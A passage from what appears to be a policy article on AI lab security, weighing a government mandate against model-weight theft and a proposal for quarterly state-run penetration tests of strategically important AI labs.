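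Help of this kind would do little for a lab that could improve its security but was unwilling to pay for it. A mandate, which the former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger favours, would deal with that. If it applied to every lab in a country, it would also remove much of the competitive penalty, because they would all slow down together. The usual argument against such a rule is that foreign competitors would still be free to go faster. But a lab that stays ahead by neglecting its security may lose its lead to a competitor that steals its model.

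A mandate could also be badly designed. If it listed particular controls, labs might keep following the list after attackers had found ways round it. Sharing a lab's most sensitive details with several agencies would give spies more places to look for them, and the suspected Chinese breach of US agencies' networks suggests that governments are vulnerable too.

One of Nevo's proposals avoids the problem with lists. He wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, as a capable state would. They would use break-ins, deception and insiders' credentials as well as software flaws, and labs would have to fix the critical weaknesses quickly. Repeated attacks on the same labs by the same teams would also produce the comparable measurements that the public record lacks, if the government published at least the grades.
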